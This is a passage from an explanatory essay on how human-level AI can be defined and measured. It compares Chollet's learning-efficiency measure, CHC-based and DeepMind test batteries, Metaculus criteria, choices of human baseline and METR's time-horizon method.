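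Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks of equal value, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.4 units of experience and the second needs 0.9, so the denominators (priors plus experience) are 0.5 and 1.0. The first system is twice as intelligent on this measure, although both would score the same on a test of skill alone.

The tasks must be unfamiliar but within human ability, and they needn't involve a body. Chollet leaves computation, time and energy out of the formula but says they could be added where they matter. The formula sets no threshold for human-level AI, but a system would qualify if it learned about as efficiently as people do when both start with similar knowledge.

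Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test general intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026) raises the concern in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that they may instead measure a talent for one kind of abstract puzzle. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap. That is reasonable, but it means a system's failure on the puzzles is more informative than its success.

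### Four hard cases

Four imaginary systems illustrate the differences. Each does everything slightly better and more cheaply than a person, except where its description says otherwise.

| System | Turing's game | Grace and colleagues' high-level machine intelligence | Legg's minimal AGI | Chollet's learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant at mathematics, poor at common sense | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on how it learns |
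| Costs a thousand times as much as a person | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes, unless computing cost counts |
| Can't remember yesterday | Passes if the game is short | Fails | Fails | Passes within a day, may fail over several |
| Team of specialised models | Passes | Passes | Passes if it works as one system | Fails unless it can learn new specialities |

The mathematician with poor common sense does badly under nearly every definition. A few everyday questions would expose it in Turing's game, and it couldn't do most jobs, although those it could do would count toward Nilsson's fraction. Morris and colleagues would probably classify it as a superhuman but narrow system, as they do AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. For Chollet, its theorems alone wouldn't show intelligence, because its developers might have produced that skill by training it on enough data.

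The definitions differ most clearly on cost. Suppose a person earns $50 an hour and an AI system costs $50,000 for the same hour's work. Turing, Legg, Müller and Bostrom, and Morris and colleagues would ignore the price, but Grace and colleagues would not count the system as high-level machine intelligence. Most definitions of human-level AI therefore don't require the cheap copies that AI-driven growth would need.

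A system that forgets everything overnight could do well in a five-minute conversation, but a second conversation the next day would reveal the problem. It would struggle in any job that involves following a case or a client for more than a day. It wouldn't be a minimal AGI either, since most people can remember the previous day. Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI with a well-educated adult in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) and found that long-term memory storage was a critical weakness of the models of the time.

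Chollet's formula would penalize forgetting indirectly. The system might learn a new puzzle very efficiently in one morning. But the formula defines experience as information that is new to the system, so relearning a forgotten lesson counts as more experience. This would lower the system's score over several days. A good diary might solve the problem altogether, because Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools.

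The same recommendation supports counting a team of specialised models as human-level AI. Burnell and colleagues point out that the human brain also has modules with different functions. An interrogator in Turing's game would see only the answers. Grace and colleagues refer to "machines" in the plural, so a different machine could do each task. The team has a problem when it meets a task that none of its members can do. For Chollet, the intelligence belongs to the engineers if they then have to build another specialist, but to the team if it can train one itself from a few examples.

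The definitions also give different results for real systems. Aguilera Briones uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to consider the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Counting performance on a chosen set of tasks could support the claim. The levels of Morris and colleagues, the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues and the ARC puzzles did not support it, and the economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results may have changed. A supporter of the claim could also say that the strict definitions set the wrong standard if AI already does most of what an educated adult gets paid for. Aguilera Briones agrees that this reply has force, but notes that it is an argument for choosing a particular definition.

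### Whether "human-level" can be made precise

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and can't serve as a theoretical definition of AGI. First, people differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources. Second, people aren't general problem-solvers in any formal sense. They are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine, so even a perfectly measured human baseline would not define generality.

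Both points are correct, but the comparison is still useful. Chollet agrees that human intelligence is highly specialised and concludes that AI research needs a human frame of reference, because human tasks are the only ones we can meaningfully assess. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which sprints, swims and sit-ups measure even though a fit person couldn't survive on Venus.

Majumdar's own remedy shows how to make the comparison precise. Anyone who calls a system general must specify a family of tasks, how often each kind occurs, how to score performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. The system's generality is then its average performance:

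$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Here A is the system, B is the budget, τ is a task, μ is the mix of tasks, Π is the score on each task, and 𝔼 is the average over tasks drawn from μ. One could define human-level AI by choosing a group of people H and requiring that $G_\mu(A;B)$ be at least as high as $G_\mu(H;B)$. This is still a social comparison, but it has a definite answer.

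Whether a system is human-level can depend entirely on the mix of tasks. Suppose the system that is brilliant at mathematics scores 100 percent on mathematics and 50 percent on everyday problems, while people score 60 and 90 percent. If half the tasks are mathematical, both average 75 percent. If a tenth are, people average 87 percent and the system 55. If four-fifths are, the system averages 90 percent and people 66. The result can also depend on the budget B. The expensive system is human-level if B is a thousand times a person's wage, but not if B is only the wage.

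Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. If 1 percent of the tasks change, an average score can move by at most one percentage point, so only a system within one point of the pass mark could fail as a result. Slightly rewording every task could lower the score far more if the system is sensitive to wording.

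Even in a precise definition, the choice of tasks depends on the purpose of the comparison. The working definition uses human-level AI to explain growth, so the relevant tasks are those of production and research, weighted by their economic value, with a budget no larger than people's wages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a definition used by forecasters that comes close on the research side: AI that can do novel science at expert level, from forming hypotheses to running experiments.

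## How a broad test battery is built

Nobody can test an AI system on everything people do, so the designer of a test battery has to choose a small sample of tasks and a way to score them. The working definition requires objective tests and a broad battery, but these requirements often conflict. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score objectively but cover little of what people can do, while a long conversation can cover almost anything but its result depends on someone's judgement.

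### Objectivity and breadth

An objective test has a scoring rule fixed in advance, so two graders give the same answers the same mark. A rule can also be applied to impressions. For example, if an organiser announced that a machine passes Turing's game by fooling half the judges, the count would be objective, but each vote would still be an impression.

Results must also be repeatable. Language models generate text partly at random, so a system may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. In their Google DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of the same task can give very different results, especially if the task has many steps. They recommend measuring the uncertainty in each score, which in practice means running the tests several times.

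The conditions of a test matter as much as its questions. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, puts a system into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the surrounding software also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. With notes alone, the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the setting for reasoning effort. The scoring rule was the same each time, so a score on this benchmark means little without the test conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

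A battery is broad if it samples from a stated space of abilities by a stated rule. Pollsters can estimate the opinions of millions of people from about a thousand answers because they know which population they are studying and choose people from every part of it. A thousand algebra problems would be a large sample of a narrow space. ARC-AGI-3 is also narrow. Its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize does not claim that scoring 99.9 percent makes the model an AGI. The Australian Computer Society's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes an expert who thinks that, because AGI is general, "there will never be a single test".

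### From intelligence tests to psychometric AI

Psychologists have been building broad batteries for more than a century. An intelligence test for people is usually a collection of short subtests, such as repeating digits, completing patterns and defining words. People who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others, and this link is stronger between some subtests than others. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of subtests whose scores rise and fall together, and they infer that each group depends on a shared ability.

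The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory organises the results of many such analyses into three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the top level as a single factor of general intelligence, called g, the middle level as 16 broad abilities, including reasoning about new problems, visual processing and short-term memory, and the lowest level as over 80 narrow abilities. The designers of almost all major individual intelligence tests have drawn on this theory since the late 1990s, so it is close to a standard guide to what such tests should cover.

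In 2003, the AI researchers Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed using human tests as a goal for AI, an approach they called psychometric AI. A successful system would do well on all established and validated tests of mental ability, including tests of IQ, creativity and mechanical skill. Psychologists had already built these tests for another purpose, so AI researchers couldn't pick only the tasks that suited their systems. Most of the field did not adopt this approach. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the research on human testing, which already has a definition of it.

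A short test battery can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to go together. A person who was excellent at calculus but remembered nothing from yesterday would be a rare medical case, but this was normal for AI models in 2025. A battery for AI therefore has to test each ability separately.

The other reason is that factor analysis can detect only abilities in which people differ. If practically everyone can recognise a chair or knows that dropped glass breaks, scores on those tasks hardly vary and don't reveal a separate ability. A list of abilities based on human differences could therefore omit things that everyone finds easy, and a machine might fail at those. Designers can add such tasks by hand, but then they rely on their own judgement as well as on the theory.

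### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll score

*A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to turn CHC theory into a test battery for AI. Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who combined the two older models into CHC theory, is a coauthor. The battery has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means a system matches a well-educated adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the ten domains from the theory. They took over seven broad abilities more or less directly, split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and combined processing speed with reaction time. They left out smell, touch and bodily movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the sense organs and limbs. Splitting long-term memory gives it a fifth of the total score, twice what it would get as one domain.

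| Domain | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve algebra problems from school competitions | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
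| Long-term memory storage | Give the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

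Each domain has smaller parts with their own standards. Common sense is worth 2 points, with no partial credit, and requires a system to score above 85 percent on a benchmark of everyday physical knowledge and above 80 percent on one of moral common sense, without using a search engine. Science is also worth 2 points. A system gets one point for a top grade in one science subject on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, and both points for top grades in two. It could therefore get full marks in science without knowing any biology. In writing, a system gets all 3 points if it scores at least 4 out of 6 on the essay section of an American graduate-school entrance exam.

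These figures make the score look more objective than it is. For some tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues give only a description and a few examples, and expect people to do the grading themselves. One such task is to speak in a natural, non-robotic voice, which is a matter of impression. Even when a task has a numerical threshold, they usually treat meeting it as necessary but not sufficient. They accept that different graders may reach different totals, and say readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. This approach lets graders use the best tests available at the time instead of a fixed dataset that becomes too easy. It is sensible for a research tool, but the variation between graders would be awkward if a verdict on the singularity depended on a few points.

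AI Frontiers attributes GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 mainly to support for images and audio, a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better mathematics. Seeing and hearing account for 10 of the points, and GPT-4 had scored zero on both. The largest gain in any one domain was 7 points, in on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 gained no points in long-term storage, retrieval or speed.

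The zero for long-term storage depends on what counts as memory. Users can give a model an entire codebase or a record of earlier conversations to read, and the model can then answer as if it remembered them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't give credit for them here. They argue that rereading everything is inefficient and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. That is a good reason to use tests that last weeks. If a system passed such a test by using good notes, the zero would be harder to justify.

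No model newer than GPT-5 has an official score. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original paper's scores. Newer models would almost certainly do better. The three points GPT-5 lost in reasoning were for inferring rules from examples and from feedback, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it could earn them. But those points would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60. A large advance in memory or vision would raise it more. Without new measurements, nobody can say how close current models are to 100.

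Fixing the list of domains in advance strengthens the design. Aguilera Briones points out that a system can't pass by excelling on a favourable subset, because nobody can drop a domain after seeing the results without openly revising the battery. However, CHC theory doesn't determine how much weight each domain should get. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability, so a system with perfect cognitive ability but no body would score 50 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues would give the same system 100 percent, though they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

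Covering many domains may not amount to generality. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus says that AGI originally meant flexible competence that transfers to new situations, not success on a fixed or curated set of tasks. Only some of the battery's reasoning tasks require a system to deal with anything really new. Marcus also coauthored *A Definition of AGI*, which says that a score of 100 on the battery "signifies AGI". His two positions are compatible if the battery is a minimum requirement, but harder to reconcile if a perfect score is enough to establish AGI.

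### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues think existing batteries, including the CHC score, miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their alternative, from March 2026, draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as intelligence testing. It also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
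- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

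Burnell and colleagues divide each faculty into more specific abilities. Memory, for instance, includes remembering to do something later, such as buying milk at the shop, and forgetting outdated information that would get in the way. Learning has six forms, including learning by practice, by watching others and from the consequences of one's actions. They distinguish learning from memory by how a system fails. A system that recalls old facts but can't take in a correction has a learning problem, while one that takes in the correction but loses it a week later has a memory problem.

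The tasks in a broad test battery should meet five requirements. Each task should isolate a particular ability, so that a failure shows which ability is weak. The tasks should be private, because a system that has already seen the answers may succeed without the ability. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and others very hard, since AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy. Several tasks with different formats should cover each faculty, because a format such as multiple choice can by itself raise or lower scores.

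Requiring private tasks makes objectivity harder to establish, because outsiders who can't see the questions can't confirm that the scoring was fair or repeat the test. An independent auditor with full access and no stake in the result would solve much of this problem. A designer could also publish old questions after replacing them.

After testing the system, researchers would give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions and plot where the system falls among them on each faculty. The result is a profile rather than a single total, and it describes what the system can do, whatever mechanism it uses. A system that remembered last week by consulting its notes could therefore, in principle, get credit for memory, which is close to the opposite of how Hendrycks and colleagues treat it.

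Burnell and colleagues see a problem with letting a system use its built-in tools during a test. A system that can search the internet, for example, will do well on a test of historical knowledge without remembering any history. They say designers must decide for each test whether to allow tools, and that people in the comparison group should at least have the same ones. A battery for the working definition should probably allow the tools that people use at work, because growth depends on output at work.

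The framework had no results when it appeared. Benchmarks existed for problem solving and some kinds of perception, but there were large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Many good benchmarks were also unsuitable because they were public. DeepMind was working with academic researchers to build the missing tests. The framework is a better specification than the CHC score in several ways, but only the CHC score has been calculated for any system.

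### Metaculus's short lists

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people predict when a specified event will happen. Its questions about general AI need criteria strict enough to settle who was right, so the question writers chose a few concrete achievements and required a single system to accomplish all of them.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks about the easier of two milestones. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises its criteria. A system must pass a fairly easy form of the Turing test and score 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns can be understood only with some knowledge of the world. Working from images of the exam pages, it must also reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game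 *Montezuma's Revenge*, using only the picture on the screen, after less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of these four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, so only the video game remained. The question requires one system to meet all the criteria, so three different models don't satisfy it, although a later model could probably do everything that its predecessors did. The game criterion may remain unmet because AI can't meet it or because nobody has run the test under the required conditions, and an open question on Metaculus doesn't show which.

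The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was also still open in early December 2026. Its forecasters' estimate was 15 April 2030, more than three years earlier than their October 2025 estimate of June 2033. These are forecasts of when a system will meet the listed criteria, which may be well before or after most people would call a system general.

*When will the first general AI system be devised*, in a copy of the question on another forecasting site, requires a single unified system to meet four criteria. One is a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine. Another is controlling a robot to assemble a one-eighth-scale model car. The other two test the system on questions across many academic subjects and on programming problems like those used in job interviews.

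Requiring a system to pass every test has an advantage over adding up points, because skill at mathematics can't compensate for clumsiness with a model car. But the choice of tests then matters a lot, since the last one passed sets the date. The scoring is also partly subjective, because the Turing test relies on judges' impressions and the question can resolve through a statement from the system's developers or a committee vote. This is practical for a forecasting site that eventually has to settle its questions, but a company's announcement would be weak evidence that its system meets the working definition.

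### What the lists leave out

These batteries differ most on abilities that written exams rarely test.

| Ability | CHC score | DeepMind's faculties | Metaculus's harder question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 20 of 100 points | A full faculty | Nothing beyond a two-hour conversation |
| Learning new skills | Mostly through memory and a few reasoning tasks | A full faculty with six forms | No separate test |
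| Social ability | A few points spread over several domains | A full faculty | Only as far as the conversation requires it |
| Movement | Left out, except for moving a mouse pointer | Control of a body or robot, as part of generation | Assembling a model car |

Only the shortest list requires a system to do physical work to pass. But it doesn't test whether memory lasts overnight, so the system from the previous section that forgets everything by the next day could pass. The CHC score covers social ability through small items, such as recognising facial expressions and understanding what another person knows. In one example, Mary carries a can of crisps to the cashier, the crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know. Answering this is quite different from calming an angry customer or noticing that a colleague has lost interest.

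DeepMind's list is the widest, but it doesn't cover touch, smell or the sense of temperature in detail, though Burnell and colleagues note that these could help a system designed for cooking or manufacturing. It also leaves out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. These matter because an AI that can check figures but seldom does would not be much use.

A battery for the working definition should weight tasks by their economic value, but none of these batteries does. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't measure specialised know-how or directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system unable to plan will struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to practical performance. One could add a sample of real jobs to either battery. The sample would need regular updating, because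 jobs change as AI takes over parts of them.

### Whether a finite list can stand for all human tasks

A finite list can represent an unlimited set of tasks if the designer draws the list at random. Suppose a system fails a fraction p of all tasks. The chance that it passes all n tasks in a random sample is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a system fails 1 percent of all tasks, its chance of passing all 300 tasks in a random sample is about 5 percent. A perfect score on such a sample would therefore be good evidence that the system fails less than 1 percent of all tasks.

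There is no complete list of human tasks, so a test designer can't draw a random sample of them. CHC theory and DeepMind's taxonomy serve as substitutes by dividing human ability into regions, so that the designer can take some tasks from each. But the designer still picks convenient tasks within a region and can't sample a region that was left out. Rare weaknesses are also easy to miss. If a system fails one task in a thousand, it has about a 74 percent chance of passing 300 random tasks without a mistake. The rare failures might be trivial, or one of them might stall an entire project.

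Developers make the problem worse once they know what is on the list. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* observes that AI teams tune their models to published test sets, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set measures only "one narrow sliver of intelligence". It suggests letting a judge design a work task that neither the AI nor the person taking the same test sees in advance, which restores some of the freedom of Turing's game. The judge's choice of task would be subjective, but the result could still be scored by a rule if the judge had to write that rule down before the test began.

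Legg gives a more systematic answer in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agrees that people can do too many things to list completely. In his procedure, researchers first assemble a very comprehensive suite of cognitive tests, measure how people perform on them, and check that the machine does as well. Then people search deliberately for tasks that humans can "clearly, typically do" but the machine can't. If they make a real effort and find nothing, Legg would conclude that the machine is probably an AGI. He accepts that an undiscovered failure might exist, but thinks it wouldn't matter for practical purposes.

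The second stage addresses the sampling problem well because the searchers don't choose tasks at random. They can look at what went wrong before, guess where the weakness lies and try many variations. Legg's example of a gap in the language models of the time was episodic memory, the rapid learning of specific events. Few benchmarks tested it, but anyone could have exposed the gap by telling a model something and asking about it the next day. A weakness that affects one task in a thousand might affect every task of a particular kind, and a searcher who thinks of that kind will find the weakness almost immediately.

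Legg's restriction to things people can clearly and typically do is essential because, with enough attempts, searchers could find some odd puzzle that defeats any system, just as visual illusions fool nearly everybody. A proposed counterexample should count only if most people in a comparison group can do the task under the same conditions. This rule would also make the second stage more objective, since searchers could propose any task, but measured human performance would decide which ones counted.

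The length of the search remains open. In the interview, Legg asks only for "some effort", which could mean an afternoon or a year. Software companies face a similar problem when they pay outsiders to find security flaws, because a month without a report is reassuring only if many skilled people were looking and the reward was worth having. Anyone using Legg's procedure for a formal verdict should therefore set the number of searchers, their access to the system, the time and the reward before the search begins. A confirmed failure would show that the system has a gap. If the searchers found none, that would support a provisional verdict, which would become stronger if a larger and better-paid team also found nothing.

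## Choosing and measuring the human baseline

Legg's procedure compares a machine with people, so its result depends on which people take the tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2020, shows how much this can matter. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding," the paper that introduced it, reports that crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, averaged 34.5 percent, and estimates that experts would score about 89.8 percent. GPT-3, the best language model tested, scored 43.9 percent, which is above human level if the baseline is crowd workers but less than half the estimated expert score.

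GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows a similar gap between two highly educated groups. Experts in a question's field got 65 percent right. People with or working towards doctorates in other fields got 34 percent, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. A system built on GPT-4 scored 39 percent. "PhD level" could therefore refer to either human score, because a physicist is a non-expert on the chemistry questions.

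Most comparisons use GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions that experts tended to get right and most non-experts got wrong. Choosing questions this way widens the gap between the groups, so the original answers aren't a fair baseline for the subset. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of about 70 percent for experts and 85 to 88 percent for the leading models, which means AI had overtaken specialists in their own subjects, at least on these questions.

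### Specialists, top scorers and panels

MMLU's human expert baseline of 89.8 percent was estimated rather than measured. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" used the 95th-percentile score on the real exams that supplied some of the questions, such as about 87 percent for US medical licensing, and made educated guesses for the rest. The baseline therefore represents a group with a different specialist for each subject.

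A specialist who scores 90 percent in one subject and does as well as a crowd worker in the other 56 would average 35.5 percent, barely above the crowd workers. Even a specialist who scored 60 percent in every other subject would average only 60.5 percent. An AI that scored 70 percent in all 57 subjects would therefore beat such specialists on the whole test but lose to each of them in their own field.

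Both comparisons are legitimate, but for different purposes. Comparing a machine with a single person tests whether its range is as wide as a human's. The committee fits the working definition better, because specialists already do most of the work in an economy. An AI that was a mediocre lawyer and a mediocre chemist would have a remarkable range but might still add little to growth.

The best individual's score is an unstable baseline because it tends to rise as more people take the test. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the top score is typically about 75 among 10 people, 85 among 100, and 92 among 1,000. An AI that scores 80 would usually beat the best of the smallest group but lose to the best of the larger ones. Burnell and colleagues describe their strongest profile using the 99th percentile, partly because the uncertainty around a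 maximum is hard to quantify.

Panels raise the standard in another way. If five people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 84 percent of the time. Real panels usually gain less, because people often make the same mistakes. But a panel that can discuss the questions might gain more, by leaving each one to whoever knows the subject.

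### A representative sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues propose giving their battery to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, which in the United States means finishing high school. They want the sample to capture the range of human ability and the results to be relevant to real-world situations, which often require knowledge that people develop by adulthood and through formal education. People and AI would get the same instructions, worked examples and answer format.

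The median of a representative sample seems a good baseline for memory, attention and everyday reasoning, which practically everyone uses. It is a poor one for accounting or organic chemistry, because most of the sample would never have studied them, and an AI could easily beat the median without being able to do the job. A test battery for the working definition should probably use the representative sample for general abilities and qualified, practising workers for job tasks.

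The sample also has to be large. With 100 people, an AI that appears to be at the median could easily be ten percentile points higher or lower. With 1,000 people, the margin is about three points. Burnell and colleagues add that even a very representative sample probably wouldn't include the full range of human ability, so an AI that beat nearly everyone in it would need further tests.

### Missing and undocumented baselines

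Published baselines are often far cruder than this. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and colleagues, which found small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and scores without any measure of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues called for more rigour and transparency and wrote a checklist for reporting human baselines.

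In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images and found similar gaps. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 reported a human score but not the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. The studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell.

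Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline must explain why and provide another point of reference, such as expert judgement. These details don't make a sample good, but they let readers tell whether "human performance" meant four graduate students or 400 practising chemists.

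### Difficulty as a share of the world population

Romero and colleagues want to replace the single human score with a scale for each ability. A task's level depends on p, the share of the world's population that would succeed at it:

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

The base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10, success at each level is ten times rarer than at the one before.

| Share of people who would succeed | Level |
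|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

An AI that can do level 2 reasoning tasks but not level 3 ones can solve problems that only 1 person in 100 can solve, but not those that only 1 in 1,000 can. These levels are more informative than "above average" or "below expert", and they let researchers compare otherwise unrelated abilities.

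No one has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from tests that many people have taken and use language models to estimate how everyone else would do. In one example from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, 19 percent of students correctly worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his paces. The researchers give a language model the question, the success rate and a description of the students, and ask it what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other factors. An estimate of 10 percent would put the question at level 1, but if the true figure were 5 percent, it should be at level 1.3.

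To check these estimates, the researchers gave language models the results of a subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when using the subgroup's own success rate. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the language models seem to have made the estimates worse. Their average error was 12 to 16 points, and the correlation between predicted and true success rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates.

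Even the good results on ICAR don't test the final step. Most people in ICAR's original sample were students, and about three-quarters lived in the United States. Predicting the whole sample's results from part of it is much easier than predicting how farmers in rural India would do, and there are no worldwide results to check against. Small errors also matter more for hard tasks. Estimating 4 percent when the true figure is 1 percent is an error of three percentage points, but it puts a level 2 task at level 1.4.

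Romero and colleagues warn that language models have Western and English-speaking biases, and they found larger errors for more culturally distant groups. Letting AI systems help set the standard for judging AI systems is also awkward, because a systematic mistake about what people find hard could raise or lower that standard without anyone noticing.

Even with better estimates, level 2 on the scale also wouldn't mean the same thing for every ability. Romero and colleagues had a language model rate the demands of each task from 0 to 5 using written descriptions, then calculated the base that best fitted the estimated success rates. For knowledge, the base was about 5, so about 1 person in 26 could do a task rated 2. For volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person, the base was about 32, so about 1 person in 1,000 could do a task rated 2. For comprehension, the base was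 close to 1, so tasks with higher ratings were hardly any rarer. The formula breaks down there because a logarithm to base 1 doesn't exist. The comprehension ratings need more work before they can be used to place an AI on a human scale.

Using the whole world population as the reference group is also debatable. It includes babies and people with cognitive decline, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this could make "human level" easier to reach than if AI were compared with educated, healthy adults. They reply that the population only sets the units of the scale, as the size of the Earth once did for the metre, and that researchers can then place any group of people on it. This lets researchers compare groups, but anyone who declares an AI human-level would still have to say which group it matched.

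### METR's time horizon

METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. Its main suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are a much more select group than DeepMind's proposed sample.

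About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that METR had no usable measurements for 29 percent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then runs each AI system on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results:

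$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here p is the AI's chance of success and t is the time a human takes. The constant α reflects how capable the system is, and β reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. With t in minutes, α = 3 and β = 0.5 give a horizon of 64 minutes, and the chance of success falls to 38 percent on tasks twice as long.

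An AI with a time horizon of two hours may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than succeeding at each one half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects time horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work.

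METR had too few long tasks, so its measurements of the best models of early 2026 were very uncertain. Planned Obsolescence gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

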